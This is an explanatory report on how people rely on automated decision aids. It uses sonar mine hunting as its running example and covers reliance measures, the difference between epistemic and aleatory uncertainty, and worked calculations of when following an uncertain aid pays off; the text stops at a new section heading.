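# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in human–machine teaming, and how they affect reliance on automation

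## Decision aids, reliance and how reliance is measured

In human–machine teaming, a person and an automated system share a task and depend on each other's contributions. The machine is often a decision aid, which gives a diagnosis, an estimate or a recommendation to a human operator, who makes the decision. Decision aids make mistakes, so the operator has to judge in each case whether to follow the advice, and a sensible judgement takes account of how uncertain the advice is and why. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more information, while aleatory uncertainty comes from chance or variability and remains even with all the available information. Researchers in psychology, human factors and machine learning study how each kind affects reliance on automation, meaning whether operators follow the advice.

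In mine hunting at sea, an unmanned vehicle surveys the seabed with sonar, and an operator examines the images to decide whether each contact (an object that stands out from the bottom) is a mine or a rock. Software marks the contacts that look like mines. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) simulated this task in a laboratory in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy volunteers at Dalhousie University searched sonar images, half of which contained an artificial mine. In some blocks of trials, a rectangle appeared around any region that the software classed as a mine. The software was right on 83% of trials. Its errors were false alarms, where it marked a mine that was not there, and misses, where it failed to mark a real one.

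The real job is harder than the experimental task. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), which tested trained military personnel on a simulation, reports that operators often work through entire datasets without encountering a threat. The software also doesn't explain why it marks something as a possible target, so operators have to learn from experience when the aid works well.

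*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes teaming as more collaborative than plain human–machine interaction, though the machine's autonomy can range from low to medium. The sonar aid has low autonomy because it only directs the operator's attention, and the operator makes every decision.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) described trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which is the most widely used. Reliance, by contrast, is an observable act, in this case reporting a mine where the aid has marked one.

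The two usually rise and fall together, but loosely. An operator short of time may follow an aid she thinks little of. She may also overrule an aid she thinks highly of, because she thinks even more highly of herself. A model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, builds this in by treating the preference for automation over manual control as a difference:

preference for automation = trust in the automation − confidence in oneself

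On this account, a tired operator can rely more on the sonar aid because she has lost confidence in her own eyes, even if her opinion of the aid has not changed.

Knocton and colleagues' experiment provides a small example of a difference between reliance and reported trust. At one setting, the software raised false alarms on 6 of 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines; at the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5. Participants who had not heard about the change became more willing to report a mine at the setting with more false alarms, as one would expect if they were following the software's rectangles, but their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the settings.

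Some of the confusion between trust and reliance comes from how they are measured. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list agreement and compliance as behavioural measures of trust, alongside questionnaires and physiological readings such as skin conductance. Researchers who count agreement as trust cannot then test whether trust leads people to agree. Reliance, in turn, is sometimes measured by what people say. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chat-based and graphical decision support in industrial tasks, reports "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions. This is closer to an attitude than to actual reliance, because people do not always do what they say they will.

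### Misuse, disuse and the silent alarm

Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows the aid whenever doing so improves the decision, and not otherwise. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two opposite failures misuse, which is following the aid when that does not improve the decision, and disuse, which is not following it when that would. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate these with overreliance and underreliance, the terms now common in work on AI.

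An operator misuses a detection aid if she reports a mine because the software has drawn a rectangle around a boulder, even though she can see that the acoustic shadow behind it is too ragged for a mine. She disuses the aid if, after a morning of checking rectangles that turned out to contain boulders, she stops looking at them properly and passes over one that surrounds a real mine. Smith and colleagues describe both dangers in undersea threat detection and add a less obvious one. An operator may stop searching an image once the software has marked one object because she assumes it has marked everything, and so rely on the aid for the unmarked parts of the image too.

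Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which they use in the narrow sense of taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* credits Meyer and others with defining both terms by what people do, without any claim about the attitude behind it.

The separation matters because an aid can deserve different amounts of each. At Knocton and colleagues' setting with few false alarms, the counts imply that a rectangle was right 39 times out of 45 (87%) and the lack of one was right 44 times out of 55 (80%). With more false alarms and fewer misses, the order reverses, with a rectangle right 45 times out of 57 (79%) and the lack of one right 38 times out of 43 (88%). Overall reliability, the proportion of cases in which the aid is right, is 83% at both settings, so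 it does not show this difference.

It is less clear whether operators adjust this way. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated unmanned aircraft in which a high false-alarm rate made people respond to alerts more slowly and less accurately. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. Most work on AI advice does not use the alarm vocabulary, and "reliance" there has the wider sense of following the aid, whatever its output.

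### Agreement and switching

To measure reliance, an experimenter must estimate what the person would have done without the advice. The usual procedure comes from research on advice between people, where a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor". The judge first answers alone, then sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI and found a procedure of this kind in 20 of them.

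Two measures of reliance are common for yes/no judgements, such as whether an object is a mine or a rock. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the agreement fraction does not separate people who followed the aid from people who had reached the same answer by themselves.

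The agreement fraction can be much higher than the switch fraction. Suppose an operator classifies 100 contacts and her first answer matches the aid's on 80 of them. On the other 20, she switches to the aid's answer 8 times. Her agreement fraction is 88%, which looks like heavy reliance, but her switch fraction is only 40%. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar gap among participants who received advice from several AI systems at once. On one task where three systems gave the same advice, the agreement fraction was 0.91 and the switch fraction was 0.56.

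Switch fractions from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as a percentage of decisions, while *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. The operator above switches in 8% of all decisions but in 40% of those where the first answer and the advice differ.

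Some experiments never collect a first answer. Knocton and colleagues' participants gave one response to each image, with the rectangle already part of the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate acceptance of advice in such experiments by using a control group. If 40% of people working without the aid disagree with its recommendation on some case, and only 25% of those who see the recommendation do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points out of a possible 40, an acceptance rate of 0.375. This group estimate does not show which individuals changed their minds.

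### The weight of advice

Many aids give a number: a price, a distance, a dose. Full agreement is then rare and people tend to move part of the way, so researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person values a house at 200,000, sees the aid's estimate of 260,000 and settles on 230,000, they have moved 30,000 of the 60,000 between their first estimate and the aid's. The weight of advice is therefore 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it.

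The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 200,000 and the advice is 202,000, a revision to 203,000 gives a weight of 1.5, although the person has barely changed their estimate. When the advice equals the first estimate, the ratio is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, therefore leaves out cases where the gap is under five units, then sets remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, discard values below 0, where people moved away from the advice, and values above 1.2. The first method counts someone who moved away from the advice as having ignored it, while the second removes that person from the data.

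Holstein and colleagues, whose participants were also pricing houses, used the midpoint of the aid's range as the advice in the formula. They allowed values slightly above 1 because participants saw a range and had to guess its midpoint. Using the midpoint creates a further difficulty in measuring reliance on uncertain advice. If the aid's range runs from 230,000 to 290,000 and a person keeps a first estimate of 240,000, the weight is 0, even though the person may have taken the range entirely seriously and read it as confirmation.

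Measured reliance also depends on the method used. In the forecasting study, the weight on advice from a "personal AI" was estimated at 0.55 using a statistical model fitted to all the forecasts, with a wide confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.70, but the weight of advice for the same source was 0.41. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it.

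### Whether following was right

None of these measures shows whether the person was right to follow the advice. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.5 whatever the house sells for. The revision halves the error, from 60,000 to 30,000, if the house sells for 260,000, but doubles it, from 10,000 to 20,000, if the house sells for 210,000.

To judge the reliance, a researcher has to bring in the correct answer. In a yes/no task the informative cases are those where the operator and the aid start out on different sides:

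| Operator's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Disuse |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misuse |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate rejection |

Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review measure reliance with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first is how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and the second is how often they keep a right first answer after wrong advice. Another ten studies use only the advice and the final answer. Critics object that this older approach credits people with good judgement when their opinion merely happened to match correct advice. The newer rates, however, leave out cases where the person and the aid make the same mistake. If an operator and an aid both mistake a mine for a rock and the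 operator keeps that answer, the older approach counts it as overreliance, while the newer rates don't count it at all.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also rise just because people follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected wrong advice on 9.7% of trials and right advice on 20.8%, so they acted appropriately on about 64%. Always following the AI would have scored 75%. Splitting the advice into parts and adding explanations raised the score from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants followed the AI more often, though they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

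Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, found a similar effect from changing the wording of an AI's advice. They asked 462 working adults to make six judgements, and the AI always recommended the option that the participant had not chosen. For one group, the message also acknowledged the participant's point of view and called the first choice understandable. This wording multiplied the odds of a switch that corrected an error by 1.8 and the odds of a switch that introduced an error by 1.5, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The switch fraction alone would have shown an increase in reliance without showing that some switches introduced errors. Because the AI's correctness depended on the participant's first answer, the study cannot show how people would respond to an aid whose accuracy was independent of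 their answers.

### Why the kind of uncertainty might matter

Telling operators why an aid is unsure might change how far they rely on it. For example, sonar software might rate each of two contacts as 60% likely to be a mine. The first lies on a type of seabed that was rare in the software's training images, so much of the doubt is epistemic. An operator who has worked on that seabed for years may be able to supply the knowledge the software lacks. The second lies on well-charted ground where rocks and mines of that size look alike at the sonar's resolution. This doubt is aleatory, and an operator looking at the same image is no better able to resolve it than the software. She would therefore have reason to rely more on her own judgement for the first contact but would gain little by doing so for the second, although the best level of reliance also depends on her accuracy and on how serious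 each kind of error is. Holstein and colleagues suggest that people may instead miss the distinction, or have too much else to process, and reduce their reliance by the same amount whatever the source of the doubt.

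## How epistemic uncertainty differs from aleatory uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more information could reduce. Its name comes from *episteme*, the Greek word for knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty, often called "aleatoric" in machine-learning papers, takes its name from *alea*, the Latin word for dice.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. That person could find the word's meaning in a dictionary, but could not look up how the coin will land.

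One decision can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, discuss the American raid that year on a compound in Pakistan where intelligence agents suspected Osama bin Laden was living. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. This uncertainty was epistemic, because bin Laden either was or was not in the compound. Uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was largely aleatory, because success depended on equipment and on how people on both sides performed that night, and the same raid, repeated many times, would sometimes have failed. A single event can also involve both kinds. A planner who believes that such raids usually succeed may doubt the assumptions behind that belief, and so be unsure of the probability of success as well as the outcome.

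For predictions, statisticians can define the difference more exactly. A statistician might predict an outcome Y, such as a house's price, from recorded information x, such as its size and age. Houses of the same size and age sell for different prices, so even someone who knew the true relationship between x and Y could not predict a price exactly. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatory uncertainty as the variance of Y among cases with the same x, written Var(Y|x). They count the rest of the uncertainty in the prediction as epistemic.

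Epistemic uncertainty can have two sources. Estimation uncertainty arises because a model learns from a limited number of examples, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. Model uncertainty arises because the model may have the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, and more examples do not correct this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that model uncertainty essentially disappears for very flexible methods such as neural networks, given certain other assumptions. Gruber and colleagues object that this requires every relevant variable to be available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications. Their objection applies to the sonar software described earlier if it works from an image alone and has no record of the seabed or the water.

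### From games of chance to risk analysis

Both ideas are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen trace the aleatory one to Pascal and Fermat, who asked in the seventeenth century how two players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game. The answer depends on outcomes that could differ each time the players resumed from the same position. The epistemic idea appeared soon afterwards, when Pascal treated belief in God as a wager whose result depends on whether God exists, which is either true or false. The two ideas persist in the disagreement between frequentists, who understand a probability as the long-run frequency of an event, and Bayesians, who understand it as a degree of belief.

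For a long time the distinction played little role in practice. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* attributes this to the success of probability theory, and in particular to the Bayesian claim that a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty whatever its origin.

Risk analysts gave the distinction a practical role again. In the United States, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee told engineers who estimate earthquake risk to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout their calculations and to show users the epistemic part in full. It defined epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge about a phenomenon, and aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave a more pragmatic definition for engineering models. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller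 sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not, so the classification depends partly on the modeller's resources.

When machine-learning researchers adopted the terms, they narrowed what counts as knowledge. Gruber and colleagues note that the older engineering literature counted expert judgement, additional variables and a better understanding of the system as knowledge. Later work on neural networks tends to assume that the model is flexible enough to fit the truth, so the only knowledge that can be missing is training examples. In a machine-learning paper, "irreducible" uncertainty may therefore mean only uncertainty that more examples of the same sort would not reduce.

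The terms came to research on human–machine teaming largely from machine learning. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) adapted their definitions partly from Hüllermeier and Waegeman and applied them to military analysts who have to work with unfamiliar AI systems at short notice. More than one party in such teams can be uncertain.

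### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Defining epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge leaves open whose knowledge is missing. The mine-hunting task involves at least three uncertainties to distinguish.

The machine's uncertainty about a contact is a property of the probabilities that the software computes for it. Tomsett and colleagues write that an image classifier's aleatory uncertainty should be high for an image that resembles the training images but lacks the features that distinguish one class from another. They write that its epistemic uncertainty should be high for an image unlike anything in the training set, such as a picture of an unknown type of object.

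The operator is also uncertain about the contact, and her uncertainty can differ from the software's in both amount and kind. A chart might show that the contact lies in a field of boulders. If the software has no access to charts, no number of additional sonar images will remove its uncertainty, which is aleatory relative to the information it receives. The same uncertainty is epistemic for an operator who has not yet opened the chart, because she can reduce it by doing so.

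The operator is also uncertain about the machine. She may not know how often it is right, on which kinds of seabed it fails, or what a displayed figure of 60% refers to. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024) points out that an operator's failure to understand a system's behaviour or outputs can create uncertainty in the team, which may slow or impede decisions. Most of the operator's uncertainty about the machine is epistemic, since training, test results and experience would reduce it. Some remains even for an operator who has studied the machine thoroughly, because she still cannot tell which contacts it will get wrong.

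Tomsett and colleagues give an example of how a machine's uncertainty about a case can reveal a gap in its training. A coalition force uses a classifier to identify enemy vehicles in camera images, and the enemy starts painting its vehicles in a new camouflage pattern. The force's analyst has not heard about the pattern and has no reason to suspect the classifier. The training images did not include this pattern, so the classifier reports high epistemic uncertainty for one of these vehicles, which alerts the analyst not to trust the label.

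Displaying a machine's aleatory uncertainty can also reduce the operator's epistemic uncertainty about the machine. Suppose sonar software is right on 80% of contacts, and its operator knows that figure but not which contacts the software is more likely to get wrong. One contact in three is so small that mines and rocks look alike at the sonar's resolution, and the software is right on 60% of these and 90% of the rest. If it displays 60% or 90% beside each contact, the operator learns where it is less reliable, although its aleatory uncertainty about the small contacts stays the same.

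This depends on calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the software is right. If the software displayed 90% confidence for contacts it got right only 70% of the time, the operator might feel less uncertain about the machine while knowing less about it than before.

In *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2024) propose a further kind, interaction uncertainty, which arises in communication between people and machines in either direction. They observe that such teams, like teams of people, need to communicate clearly about goals and actions. For example, an operator might be unsure whether a missing rectangle means that the software found nothing or that it never processed the image. Much of this uncertainty would count as epistemic under the definitions used here, because a clearer message would remove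 it. The separate name is still useful for saying where the uncertainty arises, since collecting more sonar images would not help an operator who has misunderstood the display.

### Dividing the variance

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much of an uncertainty is of each kind. Let Y be 1 if an aid's advice is right in a given case and 0 if it is wrong. Let Θ (the Greek letter theta) be the probability that the advice is right, which the operator may not know for certain. The law then says:

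Var(Y) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ)

total uncertainty = aleatory part + epistemic part

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for whether a case belongs to a given class, and it works the same way for whether an aid is right. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For a yes/no event with a known probability Θ, the variance is Θ(1 − Θ), which is largest, at 0.25, when Θ is one half, and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The E in the aleatory part means an average over the possible values of Θ, each weighted by its probability. The epistemic part measures how widely those values are spread, so it is zero when the operator knows Θ.

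Suppose the operator has two aids. She knows from long experience that aid A is right 80% of the time. Aid B is right either 95% or 65% of the time, depending on how well its training suits the waters where she is working, and she considers the two rates equally likely.

For aid A, Θ is 0.8, so the aleatory part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The epistemic part is zero.

For aid B, the variance would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if the aid suits these waters and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 if it does not. The average of the two, 0.1375, is the aleatory part. Both possible values of Θ lie 0.15 from the mean, which is again 0.8, so the epistemic part is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.1375 + 0.0225 = 0.16, the same as for aid A.

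The totals are equal because the variance of a yes/no outcome depends only on its overall probability, which is 80% for both aids. A single confidence figure therefore cannot show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two coins, one known to be fair and one whose bias could be anything. The probability of heads is one half for both, because averaging removes the difference in what the person knows. The table shows how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatory for the aids, the coins and the Swahili word.

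| Case | Possible values of Θ | Total | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Aid B | 0.95 or 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.1375 | 0.0225 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Meaning of *kichwa* | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even when a person knows nothing about a coin's bias, only a third of the variance in the outcome of a flip is epistemic, because most of the possible coins would still be unpredictable if the person knew the bias.

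Sale and colleagues interpret the epistemic part as the amount by which the expected squared error would fall if someone learned the true value of Θ. An operator who gives every recommendation from aid B an 80% chance of being right has an expected squared error of 0.16. If she found out which waters she was in and used 95% or 65% accordingly, the expected error would be 0.1375, about 14% less.

That reduction is an average over what she might find out. Her uncertainty about aid B's next recommendation drops to 0.0475 if she learns that the aid suits these waters, but rises to 0.2275, well above where it started, if she learns that it does not. Removing epistemic uncertainty can thus leave an operator less sure about the current case, even though it makes her surer on average.

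The difference between the aids is easier to see over many cases. Over 100 contacts, the operator should expect about 80 correct recommendations from either aid. For aid A, if the errors are independent of one another, the standard deviation of that number is 4, so a total below 70 would be surprising. For aid B, the standard deviation is about 15, because the total will be near either 95 or 65. The small epistemic part matters more over many cases because it affects all 100 contacts in the same direction, whereas chance errors partly cancel out. This is no reason to treat a single recommendation from the two aids differently, since either has an 80% chance of being right.

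The exact figures depend on using variance to measure uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that variance is the natural measure when the penalty for a mistake grows with the square of the error, and that a logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, which is more common in machine learning. Two people who penalize mistakes differently could therefore assign different amounts of uncertainty to the same state of knowledge.

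### Three hard cases

When someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, the uncertainty about the result changes from aleatory to epistemic. Before the toss, Θ, the chance of heads, is 0.5, and the whole variance of 0.25 is aleatory. After the toss, the coin shows either heads or tails, so Θ is 0 or 1. A bettor who cannot look has learned nothing, so the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is now epistemic. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert panel's review of the seismic committee's guidance, uses this case to argue that the label can be irrelevant to a decision, because a rational person should accept the same bets before and after the toss. The difference is that after the toss, lifting the hand would reveal the result. If the rules of the bet forbid that, the uncertainty is in practice as irreducible as it was before the toss.

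Gruber and colleagues observe that a rolled die follows physical laws, so someone who could measure its starting position and every rotation could predict the number. Its randomness would then be a matter of ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that this reasoning has limits in fundamental physics, where some irreducibility is part of the theory. It distinguishes such cases from practical irreducibility, where a richer model could in principle explain the variation. A sonar aid's errors are presumably irreducible only in the practical sense, so this report defines aleatory uncertainty relative to the information available and leaves open whether the universe is deterministic.

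Sonar errors can look random for a long time before somebody finds a pattern in them. Layers of warm and cold water bend sound, so an aid might be right on 95% of contacts in well-mixed water but only 65% where there are strong layers. If the two conditions are equally common and nobody records them, the aid's overall accuracy in the log is 80%. To an analyst with only that figure, this is aid A, and all of the 0.16 variance appears aleatory. Then a crew starts lowering a temperature probe before each survey and finds that the errors are concentrated on days with layered water. The aid is now aid B, because the probe can resolve 0.0225 of the variance, although the machine and its errors have not changed.

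A probe helps only if the crew uses it in time. If the water changed from one contact to the next without any detectable sign, the operator would have to treat every recommendation as 80% reliable, and the 0.0225 would be aleatory in practice even though its physical cause is known.

Imagine that houses of a given size and age in some city sell for 400,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50,000. Training a model on 100,000 sales instead of 100 turns a rough estimate of the average into an almost exact one, which removes nearly all the epistemic uncertainty about it. Individual prices still vary around the average with a standard deviation of 50,000, however many sales the model is trained on. Reducing that variation would take another variable, not more examples.

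Suppose now that half the houses face a park and sell for 440,000 on average, the other half sell for 360,000, and the standard deviation within each group is 30,000. Once the model includes the view, the scatter around its predictions falls from 50,000 to 30,000. The law of total variance accounts for the change, as Gruber and colleagues show for omitted variables in general:

variance without the view = average variance within the groups + variance between the group averages

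50,000² = 30,000² + 40,000²

The variances add, so standard deviations of 30,000 and 40,000 combine to 50,000 rather than their sum, 70,000. A display that split a price range into an aleatory width and an epistemic width would therefore mislead anyone who added the two.

Holstein and colleagues explain that adding variables can reduce aleatory uncertainty but generally increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of examples. If only a handful of the recorded sales involved houses facing the park, the model's estimate for such houses might be very rough. A new variable also doesn't reduce the uncertainty for every case. Gruber and colleagues prove that the variance can be higher for some values of the missing variable than it appeared to be when that variable was left out. With the sonar aid, for example, the variance on days with layered water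 is 0.2275, but the analyst without the probe would have put it at 0.16.

### The objection that the distinction is relative

In all three cases the label changed although the coin, the sonar errors and the houses stayed the same. Critics conclude that the distinction describes the analyst's model more than the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accept this much, remarking that an uncertainty may be "aleatory" in one model and "epistemic" in another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote this remark and agree that the terms have meaning only relative to a setting, which includes the variables and the type of model.

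The National Academies panel illustrates this with two models of earthquakes in a region. One assumes that earthquakes strike at random at a constant average rate. The other assumes a number of geological faults whose positions, lengths and states of stress are uncertain. If geologists know little about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty. But the fault model treats much of the randomness as ignorance about the faults, so its epistemic part is far larger. An engineer who based a design on the epistemic part would therefore be relying on a largely arbitrary choice between models. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic, a position it traces to the statistician Bruno de Finetti among others.

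Machine-learning researchers disagree among themselves for similar reasons. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a straight-line model fitted to data that follow a curve. The model predicts poorly, and more data will not help. One school calls the leftover error aleatory because no straight-line model can remove it. Another school disagrees because a curved model could. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. Some use "aleatory" for the randomness in the data, others for the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and the two need not be equal. The paper recommends starting from the decision someone has to make and asking how much of the uncertainty new data would remove.

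That proposal is close to the usual reply to the critics, which is that the distinction is useful because it shows what information would help. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend it on similar pragmatic grounds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It matters when the person can wait, decline to decide, or gather more information. For example, the owner of the sonar aid would waste money on more images of contacts that are too small to resolve, and would do better to buy a sharper sonar. Buying images of a seabed that was rare in the training set would be a better use of money.

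Some experimental evidence supports this. In active learning, a program selects which examples people should label next, because labelling is expensive. Gruber and colleagues report an experiment by Nguyen and others in which choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than choosing at random. Adding examples with high aleatory uncertainty did not help. The experiment kept the variables and the type of model fixed, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty did not shift.

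When an uncertainty is hard to classify as epistemic or aleatory, analysts can check whether the classification matters. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory faced this problem with some inputs in a nuclear safety study. They set out to classify the uncertainties in different ways and see whether the insights relevant to decisions changed. They mention the view that an ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect those insights.

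The reply succeeds only if "reducible" refers to information that somebody could actually obtain. Much of the uncertainty in the model with faults is classed as epistemic, but the engineer can't act on it if no survey can map the faults before construction begins. The National Academies panel reaches a similar view of long-lived buildings. It argues that the decision should depend on how much of the total uncertainty new knowledge might explain during the building's life, rather than on how much today's model labels epistemic, because a later rise in the estimated hazard could force expensive alterations.

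An operator with a sonar contact on her screen has a few minutes or hours to get more information, which might be a chart, a temperature reading or a second pass from another angle. Uncertainty that this information could reduce is epistemic for her purposes. An engineer planning next year's version of the software can also collect new training images or fit a different sensor, so some of the uncertainty that the operator has to treat as aleatory is epistemic for the engineer.

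## How much an operator should rely on an uncertain aid

Suppose the sonar operator is right on 75% of contacts when she works alone. For each contact, she must either adopt the aid's answer or keep her own. Both aids from the earlier example have an expected reliability of 80%. Aid A is right 80% of the time, while aid B is equally likely to have a reliability of 95% or 65%.

If she has one contact to judge and will never use the aid again, she should therefore follow whichever aid she has. Some people dislike unknown odds and would prefer A, but this preference would not make them right more often. She should treat the two aids differently only if she can learn something about them or has more than one decision to make.

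### What finding out is worth

If the operator can find out B's true rate before she decides, perhaps by measuring the water temperature, she can follow the aid when the rate is 95% and rely on her own judgment, which is right 75% of the time, when it is 65%. Her expected accuracy then rises from 0.80 to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85, or five more correct answers in every hundred. She can't gain anything this way with aid A, because she already knows its rate and its errors follow no pattern she could detect.

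She gains only if what she learns leads her to stop following the aid. An operator who is right 60% of the time alone would gain nothing from learning B's rate, because she would follow B even at 65%. An operator who is right 80% of the time alone would gain the most, 7.5 percentage points, because she initially has no reason to favour either the aid or herself. The epistemic part of the variance is 0.0225 for all three operators, so it does not measure how much each would gain from learning B's rate.

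### Responding to an early error

Now suppose a diver inspects each contact afterwards, so the operator learns whether the aid was right. B's first recommendation turns out to be wrong. This would happen 5% of the time if B were the better version and 35% of the time if it were the worse one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the better version falls from one half to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125

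and B's expected reliability falls to 0.125 × 0.95 + 0.875 × 0.65 = 0.6875. That is below her own 75%, so she should stop following B after a single mistake. The same mistake by aid A should change nothing, because she already expected one recommendation in five to be wrong.

| Results seen so far | Expected reliability of A | Expected reliability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One right | 0.80 | 0.83 |
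| One wrong | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Four right, one wrong | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Ten right, one wrong | 0.80 | 0.91 |

An error matters much less after a run of successes. Once B has been right ten times, one mistake leaves its expected reliability at 91%, and the operator should go on following it. The calculation depends only on the totals of correct and incorrect recommendations, so an operator who sees the error first and then four correct recommendations should start following B again. She will see those four only if she leaves the aid running while she relies on her own judgement. If she switches it off after the first mistake, she will never find out how reliable it is, and there is a one in eight chance that it is right 95% of the time.

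### Errors with a shared cause

Over 100 contacts, the number of correct recommendations has a standard deviation of about 15 for B, against 4 for A. The figure for B comes from adding two variances:

100 × 0.1375 + 100² × 0.0225 = 13.75 + 225 = 238.75

The first term, which comes from chance errors, grows in proportion to the number of contacts, while the second, which comes from not knowing which version of B she has, grows with the square of that number.

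The wider spread matters if errors do more harm when many occur together, but not if each error does the same harm and only the total counts. For example, 30 or more errors might force the crew to repeat a survey. The chance of that many errors is about 1% with aid A and about 44% with aid B. The effect appears even with two recommendations. The probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for A and 0.0625 for B, and the difference of 0.0225 equals the epistemic part of B's variance. A second system trained on the same images would probably share B's weakness, so agreement between the two should reassure the operator less than it would if their errors were independent.

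### When a test or a trial period pays

The shared cause also makes B worth testing, because its first few results are evidence about all the later ones. The crew could run B on ten contacts whose identity they already know. The operator should then follow B if it makes at most one error and otherwise rely on herself. This raises her expected accuracy on later contacts from 0.80 to about 0.837. That increase is roughly three quarters of what she would gain by knowing B's rate for certain.

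The test is worth its cost if

cost of the test < gain in accuracy per decision × number of decisions to come × cost of an error

If the operator still has 100 contacts to judge, the ten-contact test should prevent about 3.7 errors. If she has only ten, it should prevent about 0.4, which might still justify the test if an error could sink a ship. Testing A would not be worth any effort. A trial period during ordinary work can take less effort than a separate test, since the operator is judging the contacts anyway, but she learns from it only if someone later establishes what the contacts were.

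A second sonar pass from another angle gives new evidence about the contact itself, so it can be worthwhile with either aid. The operator should make the pass when the chance of correcting a wrong answer justifies the time it takes.

### Choosing when to follow

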